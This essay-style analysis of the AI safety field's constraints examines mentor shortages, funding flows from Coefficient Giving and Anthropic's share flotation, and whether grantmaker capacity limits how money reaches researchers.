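A mentor can support twice as many juniors at 80% as at 60%, so an employer who hires one person at 60% gives up the chance to hire two at 80%. With enough applicants, it makes sense to turn down the person at 60%, even if they are good and the salary is no problem. That person might reach 80% after a year of training, but by then they might work for someone else. Each employer therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, although the field as a whole would benefit from it.

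The model also explains why employers rely on references. An employer has to estimate s before hiring anyone. A publication shows that a project went well but not how often the researcher had to ask for help, which a former supervisor knows. Overestimating s reduces how many others the employer can hire. If an employer expects someone to solve 90% of problems alone and the true figure is 60%, that person needs four hours of help a week instead of one, which leaves room for three fewer colleagues who could solve 90% alone.

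The stronger evidence that supervision is the limit comes from Teichman, who heard about the problem from organisations that had money to hire. Selectivity alone doesn't prove it, since an employer short of money would also take only the best applicants.

Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that this way of dividing work raises the output of US lawyers by at least 30%. The gain in AI safety could be smaller, because mentors in a new research field are less likely than law partners to have seen their juniors' problems before. But juniors in a new field probably need help more often, which would tighten the limit on supervision.

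### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

A shortage of supervisors tends to last, because it takes supervisors to train new ones. Suppose each supervisor trains two juniors at a time, the training takes four years, and a fifth of the juniors become supervisors. Ten supervisors would then train 20 juniors in four years, and four of those would become supervisors. The number of supervisors would grow by 40% over that period, or a little under 9% a year with compounding.

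Staff numbers at AI safety organisations have grown by roughly 40% a year. If the number of juniors kept growing at that rate while the number of supervisors grew by 10% a year, the number of juniors per supervisor would double about every three years. Before long, either each junior would get much less supervision or organisations would have to stop hiring juniors.

The estimate of 10% annual growth depends heavily on its assumptions. With four juniors per supervisor, growth would be about 20% a year. If training also took two years instead of four, it would be about 40%, enough to keep up with the field. But if 5% of supervisors left the field every year, the original 10% would fall to 5%. Experienced people arriving from other fields also make a large difference. In a hypothetical field with 300 supervisors, 10% growth means 30 new ones a year, so another 30 a year from elsewhere would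 double the growth.

The pool of supervisors actually seems to be growing faster than 10% a year. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an article by someone who helps run MATS, the number of researchers working in the field grows by about 25% a year. Applications to be a MATS mentor grow by about 50% a year, and applications from would-be fellows grow faster still. Many people who apply to be mentors may not be good at it, and some may have been supervising for years before they applied. Even so, 50% growth would be surprising if the pool of supervisors were growing by only 10%. The gap between mentors and would-be fellows may be widening, but probably more slowly than in the example.

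### Shortages outside research

People who think talent is scarce often say that research managers, operations staff, leaders, founders and grantmakers are scarce too. Except for grantmakers, there is less evidence for these shortages than for a shortage of research supervisors.

The case for research managers is the best of the four. They help researchers plan and finish projects, and don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves. A co-author of the 2024 MATS report estimated that a manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more Iterators and is worth two and a half to five employees, if it can find people for the manager to manage. Commenting on the same report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said managers were the team's most important hire. The team had struggled to fill the job because it wanted someone with experience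 in research or engineering who also enjoyed managing people and believed in its agenda.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also lists research managers as a substantial bottleneck, because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. The claim rests largely on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, which employs research managers. In October 2026, MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) advert asked for only two to five years of experience in any of several areas, including project management, technical research and mentoring. Many thousands of people have that, so if MATS struggles to fill the job, a lack of interest or of knowledge about the field is a more likely reason than a lack of management experience.

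*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* bases its account of operations hiring partly on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but want people who already know AI safety to run programmes. For senior posts, they often have to choose between committed junior people and experienced people who care less about the mission. An opening may attract hundreds of applicants and almost none whom the employer considers suitable. Five interviews are too few to show whether this is because suitable people are rare or because employers ask for more knowledge of the field than the work requires.

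The evidence that leaders are scarce is mostly anecdotal. Żurek had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader. She points out that the problem can be invisible from outside, because a researcher may take the job out of duty when nobody else can be found. A 2024 survey ranked leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for, but it covered effective altruism as a whole.

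The claim that founders are scarce has the least evidence. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that research jobs offer better pay and more status than starting an organisation, and that people who worry about catastrophic risks tend to dislike taking risks themselves. Both are plausible reasons to expect a shortage, but they don't show that one exists. The author admits that he has less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. One critic replied that someone who just wants more safety researchers could join a large organisation and help it recruit. Another thought that people overestimate how much a founder increases what other people achieve, because recruits tend to drift towards easier and less useful problems. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and no incubator (a programme that helps new organisations start) that had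 reported one.

### Whether higher pay would end the shortage

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* credits Vipul Naik with a version of the objection that a shortage exists only at a given salary, so organisations might simply not be paying enough. Employers' statements give this objection some support. In 2015, 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. If a researcher is worth millions a year, an employer should be willing to offer far more than a normal academic salary.

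80,000 Hours replied in 2015 that higher pay wouldn't help much in AI safety, because few people were interested and the skills took many years to acquire. If training takes four years, a raise offered at the end of 2026 couldn't produce a new supervisor until the end of 2030. Until then, an organisation that pays more can only attract existing supervisors, and the field gains little if they come from another safety organisation.

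AI companies make experienced researchers harder for nonprofits to hire, since they want the same people and can pay more. A nonprofit that raised a salary from, say, $200,000 to $300,000 would still offer less than the annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 that Anthropic pays experts on its short placements. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) helps explain why pay at the top can rise so far. When experts can work through teams, a small advantage in knowledge improves the work of many people, so income differences among the most skilled grow. An AI company with large teams and a lot of computing power may get more out of the same expert than a nonprofit with ten staff, and so be willing to pay more.

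This reply assumes that the missing people can't come from outside the field, which is more true of some roles than others. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time on it. Iterators from other fields could need six months or more of preparation. Amplifiers were in good supply elsewhere, and organisations often successfully hired people with little background in AI safety for this role.

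Higher pay should therefore do more to end a shortage of managers than a shortage of people who can set a research agenda. Employers can also split the job. Google DeepMind has separate roles for managing people and leading research, so it doesn't need to find both skills in one person. An organisation that can't find a senior researcher to do both may be able to hire an experienced manager fairly quickly, leaving its senior researchers more time for the scientific questions that only they can answer.

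## The view that money is scarce

Raising salaries or hiring managers costs money, and plenty of AI safety nonprofits say they don't have enough. The clearest case is Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, which sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser*. It was hiring at the time and had a strong pool of applicants. It expected to hire at least three researchers, but thought it might have to hire fewer than it considered best. Its 2026 budget was $4.1 million for about 13 staff, or $5.1 million for about 16 if donors gave enough, so each extra post cost roughly $320,000 a year, including events and overheads. Forethought was much like Organisation B, the imaginary nonprofit that had found good people and couldn't afford them.

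Other groups published funding gaps around the same time. The AI Policy Institute, which does polling and public education, planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026 and had about $1.8 million. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted $400,000 to expand. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for safety laws. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced in 2025 that it would have to shut down unless it found new money within 30 days, and it has since closed.

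But fundraising targets partly reflect ambition. The AI Policy Institute had spent $1.12 million in 2025, so its gap came from a plan to more than triple its spending. Gaps can also close quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest nonprofits, asked for $6 million in December 2025 and raised $3.4 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In January an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Some groups did well from the start. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single research nonprofit secured more than $30 million in commitments in a year.

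The best evidence that good work goes unfunded comes from small grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders by a small grantmaking platform, reports on grantmaking.ai, a new $1 million funding round. The round received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 got money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. At the round's average of about $30,000 a grant, less than $1.8 million more would have paid for all 58. The reviewers may have been more generous with endorsements than they would have been with cash, but even if half of the 58 were poor, the round left 29 good, cheap projects without money.

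Independent researchers also lost one of their main funders. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, worth $5–6 million in total, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. In August 2026 its managers decided to step back and close it (*Closing the LTFF*). Lack of money doesn't fully explain this, because the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals and over work close to policy. BlueDot has since filled much of the gap. By 1 November 2026 it had made over 1,200 grants worth about $9 million, nearly all of them in 2026.

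### Pay and computing

Nonprofits usually pay less than AI companies. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, advertises $160,000 fellowships at its AI institute, with alignment among the priority subjects. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs grant rounds, offers software engineers $250,000 to $350,000. The lowest annual rate for Anthropic's short placements is $350,000, which is more than Forethought's whole budget per employee. The comparison is rough because these are different jobs.

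Salaries also understate the difference, because company staff own shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that about half of Anthropic's employees have pledged a total of about $23 billion of stock to charity. The company has 5,300 employees (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so the pledges average more than $8 million per participant, and that excludes the shares they plan to keep. A few early employees probably account for much of the total, but no nonprofit can offer anything similar.

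The gap in computing between nonprofits and AI companies is smaller, at least for newcomers. MATS will give technical fellows in its winter 2027 cohort up to $16,000 a month for computing, about the same as Anthropic gives its own fellows. However, a nonprofit can't buy access to models that a company hasn't released.

Coefficient Giving seems willing to pay to narrow both gaps. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top people. Pay at a group that Coefficient likes may now depend more on what the group is willing to ask for than on how much money Coefficient has.

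### The money in view

Manifund's estimates of philanthropic giving to AI safety, updated on 1 November 2026, look like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly not, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
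| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Four smaller funders, including BlueDot | $7 million | $33 million | Yes |

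The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. But some rounds have far exceeded their forecasts. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million.

Coefficient's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The drop slightly overstates how much the field has diversified, because Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons.

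Only about $140 million, or 8% of the 2026 total, comes from funders that generally accept applications. The true share is somewhat higher because one of Coefficient's teams also accepts applications. Most of the rest goes to projects that funders seek out or that answer a specific call. Much less money than the total is therefore available to a researcher whom no grantmaker has heard of.

The $1 billion from Coefficient is a forecast, and there are reasons to treat it as the upper end. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected roughly that much in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the autumn, Coefficient's public records listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Those records didn't include three large commitments: $160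 million to a new alignment research group called Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. With these, the known total is nearly $530 million, and some of it covers more than one year.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, animal welfare and everything else. The two forecasts are consistent only if AI receives nearly all of that $1 billion, or if they count multi-year commitments differently. Even the visible $530 million would exceed the $409 million Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

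The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is less certain. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients.

Governments and companies add money with narrower conditions:

- The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from a group of backers that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.
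- AI Forge, a programme of two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers awards of about $1.5 million for one year of research led by US universities.
- The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing worth $250 million over five years, for research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents.

An independent researcher in Brazil or a lobbying group in Washington could use none of these directly.

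### What Anthropic's flotation adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each. Four sources of charitable money depend on those shares. The table gives Canelakes's figures, some of which come from estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

| Source | Value | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
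| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 | Pledged through a company programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $53 billion at $95 | Depends on employees' pledges | No separate date |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 | Shares already in the fund, which Anthropic owns | No timetable |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the recipients, amounts or dates. Employees' gifts may also be slow to reach working charities, because many will go through donor-advised funds, where donors can leave money for years after claiming the tax deduction.

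None of the four has an announced share for AI safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the Public Benefit Fund for other giving, such as help with AI's effects on jobs. Canelakes lists four separate commitments that Anthropic has already made, worth $440 million. Only $40 million of that bears directly on AI safety, and it goes to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, rather than to research. Pollard found that charities for the global poor and for wild animals were preparing for the same donors.

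A small share would still make a large difference. The four sources are worth about $250 billion at the offer price. If the donors gave away a tenth of that each year and 2% of the gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about $500 million a year, more than Coefficient gave it in 2025. On 23 November the shares were only 6% above the offer price. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (Fortune, December 2026). At that price, the field would receive over $700 million a year.

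Nonprofits have reason to be careful about counting on money they have not yet received. In 2022 some were relying on grants promised by the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when FTX collapsed. Jeff Kaufman, a nonprofit director interviewed in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, points out that gifts from Anthropic's staff differ in that nobody would claw them back if the share price fell, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. But a fall would shrink any gifts they hadn't yet made. EA Funds expects the money to come. In August it launched a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because it thinks the field has too few organisations to absorb the money.

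### Why one dollar does not always replace another

Even if Coefficient Giving had enough money for every good project, some projects would still go short. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains why. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. For example, some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. In policy work, a group's influence also depends on who funds it. A right-of-centre group gains credibility from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European donors.

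Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want no more than a minority of their income to come from any one funder. This can leave a group short of money while its main funder would gladly give more. If a group limits one funder to a share c of its budget, the most that funder can give is:

outside money × c / (1 − c)

If Coefficient can provide at most 40% of a group's budget and other donors give $3 million, the group can accept only $2 million from Coefficient, for a total of $5 million. Another $1 million from other donors would let it accept about $670,000 more from Coefficient. With a limit of 50%, each outside dollar would let it accept one more from Coefficient. Muehlhauser cites the wish to diversify funding as one reason that groups Coefficient rates highly still have funding gaps.

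Coefficient estimated in 2025 that the grants it recommends to other donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It was recruiting donors at the time, which is a reason to discount the figure, and its own giving has grown a lot since. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the field can badly need money from some donors while having trouble spending another donor's money well.

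Relying on one funder also affects what grantees choose to do. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that a single programme officer's uncertain judgement can virtually decide whether a grantee survives. Its author has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Resolution is an extreme case, since Coefficient is its only funder for now. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says Resolution hopes to bring in other funders once it has results.

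Some organizations refuse money from AI companies and from some of the people who own shares in them. METR, which tests the companies' models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. An extra billion dollars from Anthropic's staff would not directly increase METR's budget. It could even hurt METR if better-funded groups used the money to offer its researchers higher salaries.

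Critics also expect such donors to favour work that suits the companies. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, thought groups that want to halt or slow AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, were unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money, while groups that test models or work on alignment could do very well. Most of the money hasn't moved yet, so this is still a prediction. There is at least one counterexample, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and still gave MIRI $10 million. (He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025, so that they would not profit personally.)

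Donors could have this bias without intending it, because many people at Anthropic and at the nonprofits share a view of which risks matter, and donors tend to fund work whose value they already see. If donors are biased in this way, the field's income could triple and still leave almost nothing for advocacy that the companies dislike. A dollar from a donor with no stake in AI would then be worth much more to that advocacy than the average dollar in the field.

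Donors with AI shares also tend to gain and lose money together. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for checking AI companies, perhaps when outside checks were most needed. MIRI thinks that weak cryptocurrency markets may have similarly reduced donations to its 2025 appeal.

Timing can make money scarce even for groups that funders like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round to applicants on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, although it also makes some faster grants. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two sets of AI safety grants in the summer and had announced neither by 1 November. BlueDot decides on small grants in about five days, but its largest grants are $200,000, which would last two months at an organisation that spends $1.2 million a year. Most of Anthropic's employees can't sell their shares before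 spring 2027, so a group that runs out of money in January will need other donors.

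## The view that people and money fail to find each other

*EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous post on the EA Forum in March 2019, argued that effective altruism was held back by the difficulty of deciding who should get its money. The movement had billions of dollars, and many talented people who couldn't find work in it. The writer thought at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use the money to employ them, and knew five of the founders personally. He stayed anonymous because criticising funders might have hurt projects he was involved in. Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, credits the post to Toon Alfrink.

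Alfrink considered two reasons why the money wasn't reaching new organisations. Funders might have judged them too weak, or might have had too few staff to assess them properly and so waited or gave to an established group instead. He expected that both happened, but his two examples were of understaffing. One group got as far as an interview, then learned that the funder lacked the expertise to judge its project and relied more on references. Another approached four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and admitted that it couldn't review the application properly.

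Most of the grantmakers who replied thought too few projects were ready for a decision. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work to build the movement, had just run its first open application round and had time to spare. The fund supported about a quarter of the applications. About half were clearly too weak, and a closer look at the borderline ones confirmed the manager's first impression. The manager thought the fund needed to mentor people and seek out projects more than it needed to vet applications. A year later it still received only about 12 applications per round.

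A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought Alfrink was roughly right, but wouldn't have called the problem vetting. Funders had already made the easy grants. The remaining ones took more work, because somebody had to advise an inexperienced team, change a project's focus or find the project in the first place. Another reply located the shortage in the time of a few senior experts. New staff at a funder would help less than one might expect, since they would have to consult the same experts. (A sceptic answered that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts either, and judge mainly the team.)

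One commenter pointed out that the vetting a funder needs rises with its standards, from none if it has no standards to more than it could ever do if they are impossibly high. Much of the argument in 2026 has been about whether funders' standards are right.

### What a grantmaker's time buys

Hazell (2026) revived the argument in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* at the end of March, a few weeks after leaving Coefficient Giving. While there, he regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved money get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason. By his rough count, Coefficient's relevant staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and he thought the available money was growing quite a bit faster. He also expected that having more grantmakers would attract more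 money, because donors give more readily when somebody can find and check projects for them.

In May, Luke Muehlhauser estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that hiring one fewer usually meant this money would go unspent for another year. Coefficient often ended a hiring round with fewer people than planned, and when a strong candidate turned it down, the post often stayed empty. In its hiring notice for the same round, Coefficient gave a lower average of over $10 million a year per grantmaker, though it said many moved more than $50 million in their first year.

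How much money a grantmaker moves depends on the kind of work:

- Renewing a grant to a group that has done well can be quick, although some grantmakers use the occasion to discuss strategy or push the group to expand.
- Assessing an application means investigating people the funder may not know, and often reshaping their plan.
- Creating an organisation means working out what the field lacks, designing a project to supply it, and persuading a suitable founder to run it.

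Muehlhauser says that creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two. He wants dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors. Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it also set out to hire several recruiters to help find founders, and expected too few qualified applicants for that job as well.

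None of these sources says how many hours each kind of grant takes, so the numbers in this example are invented:

| Work | Hours per grant | Size of grant | Money moved in a 1,600-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a grant | 40 | $2 million | $80 million |
| Assessing an application | 40 | $500,000 | $20 million |
| Creating an organisation | 400 | $2 million | $8 million |

A grantmaker who split the year equally between the three would move $36 million, about three quarters of it in renewals. Colleagues would probably have made most of those renewals anyway, perhaps a few months later. So the amount a new hire moves overstates how much spending the hire adds. It could still understate the hire's value if grants to the new organisations turn out much better than the average grant.

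### The objections to hiring more grantmakers

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claim about idle money confusing. He could immediately name five organisations he thought could use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund hires people like him for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this is easy and works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it's hard, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

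Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes may still need money. The group may want to depend less on Coefficient. It may have good uses for more money that don't meet Coefficient's standard. Its needs may have grown since the last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in Coefficient's queue.

More grantmakers would help with the queue and with groups whose needs have grown. They wouldn't help a group that wants other donors, and would help one below Coefficient's standard only if a closer look changed its assessment. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups and didn't say how common each reason was, so his answer doesn't show how much of the gap more staff would close. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

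Quick grantmaking can do good on average and still miss things. Muehlhauser knew facts about some of the fund's grantees that made him doubt them. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, while the fund mainly responds to applications. This explains why Coefficient wants permanent specialists. But Alexander seems to be right that Coefficient could also hire temporary evaluators for two months to work through its queue, if the money would otherwise sit unused for a year.

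Marcus Abramovitch, who has made small AI safety grants himself, doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He divided about 1,400 people in the field by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each. If the average organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and he thought one person could handle many more. Company and government researchers need no grants, which reduces the load further. A Coefficient grantmaker who writes as cb replied that the ratio should count the people who could work in the field if somebody funded them, rather than those already in it. Abramovitch answered that this might include nearly everyone on Earth. He added that if grantmakers can't find enough to fund, perhaps some of them should do the research or start the organisations themselves.

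cb is right that the ratio can't settle the matter. In the example above, one grantmaker can renew 40 grants a year or create four organisations, so 28 people per grantmaker could be far too few or far too many. But cb's reply showed only that the work takes time. It didn't show that these people do more good as grantmakers than they would do elsewhere, which was Abramovitch's other point.

Aaron Scher raised a similar doubt in July. He thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, extra staff to assess applications would have little to do, and the value of a new grantmaker would depend on whether grantmakers can create good organisations. Scher had seen no evidence that justified confidence that they can. Hazell had a queue of good proposals, which suggests that strong applicants weren't quite so scarce. Both may be right, since a funder can have more decent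 proposals than it can read and still get few for the gaps it most wants to fill.

The public evidence on creating organisations consists of success stories. 80,000 Hours describes how Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship. The institute had already considered it, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Individual donors sometimes do the same on a smaller scale. One paid for five weeks of work on AI consciousness by the philosopher Robert Long, who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. According to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model. Grantmakers chose these examples, and Hazell says many of the most impressive ones are too sensitive to publish. Scher's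 question remains open without a count of failed attempts.

### Whether funders could lower their standards

Funders could also investigate grants less thoroughly. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this, and Hazell replied in June that funders already were. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation.

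In August, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Its staff can't have grown nearly enough to explain the increase, so its procedures, as well as the number of grantmakers, must have been holding back a good deal of money. Larger grants also helped, because a $160 million grant doesn't take 80 times as long to assess as a $2 million one. Coefficient still calls staff time the main limit on its impact. It will take a few years to find out whether the faster grants are worse than the slower ones.

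Other commenters wanted Coefficient to lower its hiring standard. Robi Rahman asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but many rounds produced too few people who met the standard, and managers had little time to supervise weaker hires. Critics found this hard to reconcile with tens of millions of dollars going unspent. Hazell had given a better explanation in April. He said a manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, but a bad grant does more damage and is harder to check quickly. He also thought Coefficient had probably hired too slowly. The harm a weaker grantmaker would do partly answers the objection, but nobody showed that this harm, even with the salary added, came close to the value of the grants left unmade.

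### What it costs to apply

Muehlhauser had extended the deadline for that hiring round because too few people had applied. In June, a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received more than 1,500 applications for ten or more posts across five teams. Most of the applicants may have been unsuitable, so the total doesn't prove that the shortage was imaginary, although several readers took it as proof.

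The complaint was also about how employers advertise. In its hiring notice, Coefficient had urged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified, and said most of the roles didn't require deep technical expertise. It later told rejected applicants that prior exposure to AI safety or a neighbouring field had helped candidates stand out. Someone without that exposure could easily have misjudged their chances. Alexander said organisations were begging for people and then turning away thousands of smart applicants, and that this was the main reason he no longer urged friends to apply. Broad calls like this can leave employers with more applications but fewer good ones if suitable people stop responding.

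Inviting doubtful candidates can still make sense. Suppose the invitation brings in 500 extra applicants who spend three hours each, and one of them is hired as a grantmaker. Together they spend 1,500 hours, almost a year of one person's work. That time is well spent if the new grantmaker distributes $30 million that would otherwise have been delayed, although the rejected applicants would probably have wanted to know their odds beforehand. Spending as many hours to fill a place on a short fellowship is much harder to justify.

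Fellowship applications can take much longer than three hours. One student who applied to seven programmes for 2025 and 2026 logged about 60 hours, 22 of them on MATS. The general MATS application took 4 hours, the applications to individual streams 13, a coding test 2 and a work test 3, but MATS did not make an offer. The application to ERA, another fellowship, took three and a half hours and led to an offer. SPAR, a part-time online programme, rejected the student even though two of its mentors were interested, apparently because of a misunderstanding about how selection worked. The student got a place after contacting the organisers.

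MATS has admitted 4–7% of applicants in recent cohorts, or one in every 14 to 25. If applicants spend ten hours each on average, they spend a total of 140 to 250 hours for every place. A 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week is 480 hours of work, so the applications would take roughly 30% to 50% as much time as the fellowship itself. The share would be lower if one counts the extensions that most fellows get. Ten hours may also be too high now, since applicants reach the stream stage only after passing an initial screening.

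Applicants put in nearly all of the time that repeated assessments take. A programme that adds an hour-long task to its application learns something about every candidate and only has to mark the results, so it has little reason to check whether another programme has already tested the same thing. Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, accepts the coding scores and references that applicants have already given to MATS, but programmes mostly assess each person from scratch. Some of the repetition is useful, because mentors want different things and a second assessment can correct a mistake in the first, but a second test of basic programming probably adds little.

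Choosing where to apply takes time too. Garg had to collect the projects and streams of four fellowships by hand to see what research they offered together.

Grant applicants have similar problems. Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several donors share applications and assessments, says that the average wait for a charitable grant is more than six months and that applicants often have to approach dozens of funders and rewrite their case for each. It is promoting an alternative, so it may be describing the worst cases. Applicants also learn little from a refusal. In 2021, Alfrink applied for a grant he thought he had a 20% chance of getting, and the reply was simply no. He calculated that this gave him about 0.3 bits of information, which is about a third of what one learns from a coin toss (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). He couldn't tell whether to improve the project, reframe it or give it up.

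### Why employers rely on people they know

Employers and funders can save much of this effort by choosing people they already know. Before its first open round, the EA Meta Fund had found all its grantees through personal contacts. Employers of technical researchers told MATS in 2025 that they prefer a recommendation from a trusted colleague to a CV or an interview.

This preference can be reasonable and still shut out good people. Suppose that 3% of unknown applicants would suit a job, against 30% of those whom a colleague recommends. The employer uses a work test that 80% of suitable people pass, along with 10% of unsuitable ones. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives the chance that someone who passes is suitable:

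| Applicant | Before the test | After passing one test | After passing two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 3% | 20% | 66% |
| Recommended | 30% | 77% | 96% |

An employer who needs to avoid a bad hire would take the recommended applicant after one test and turn down the unknown one, even if both are equally good and did equally well. The unknown applicant could almost catch up by passing a second test, but somebody has to design and mark it. A shortage of vetting therefore hurts outsiders most. It can leave a job unfilled while a suitable person is looking for work, as the matching view predicts.

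Contacts also give applicants information. Alfrink suspected that people close to grantmakers got funded more often because they could find out what the grantmaker wanted. In the 2026 debate, a commenter who felt qualified to assess grants in a related area had messaged a couple of people to ask whether it was worth applying to Coefficient and heard nothing back, whereas a friend of the team could have found out quickly.

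Grantmakers know that their networks limit them. Muehlhauser says that much of Coefficient's success in creating organisations came from founders outside its immediate circle. But finding such founders takes more staff time than calling someone a colleague already trusts, so a funder with too few staff will tend to rely on its network.

### A separate constraint or a shortage of one kind of talent

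If vetting is scarce, funders could try to pay for more of it. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money that donors let them allocate. At that rate, $1 billion in grants would provide $20 million, enough to pay 100 evaluators $200,000 each. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide, so a lack of money for salaries can't explain the low number.

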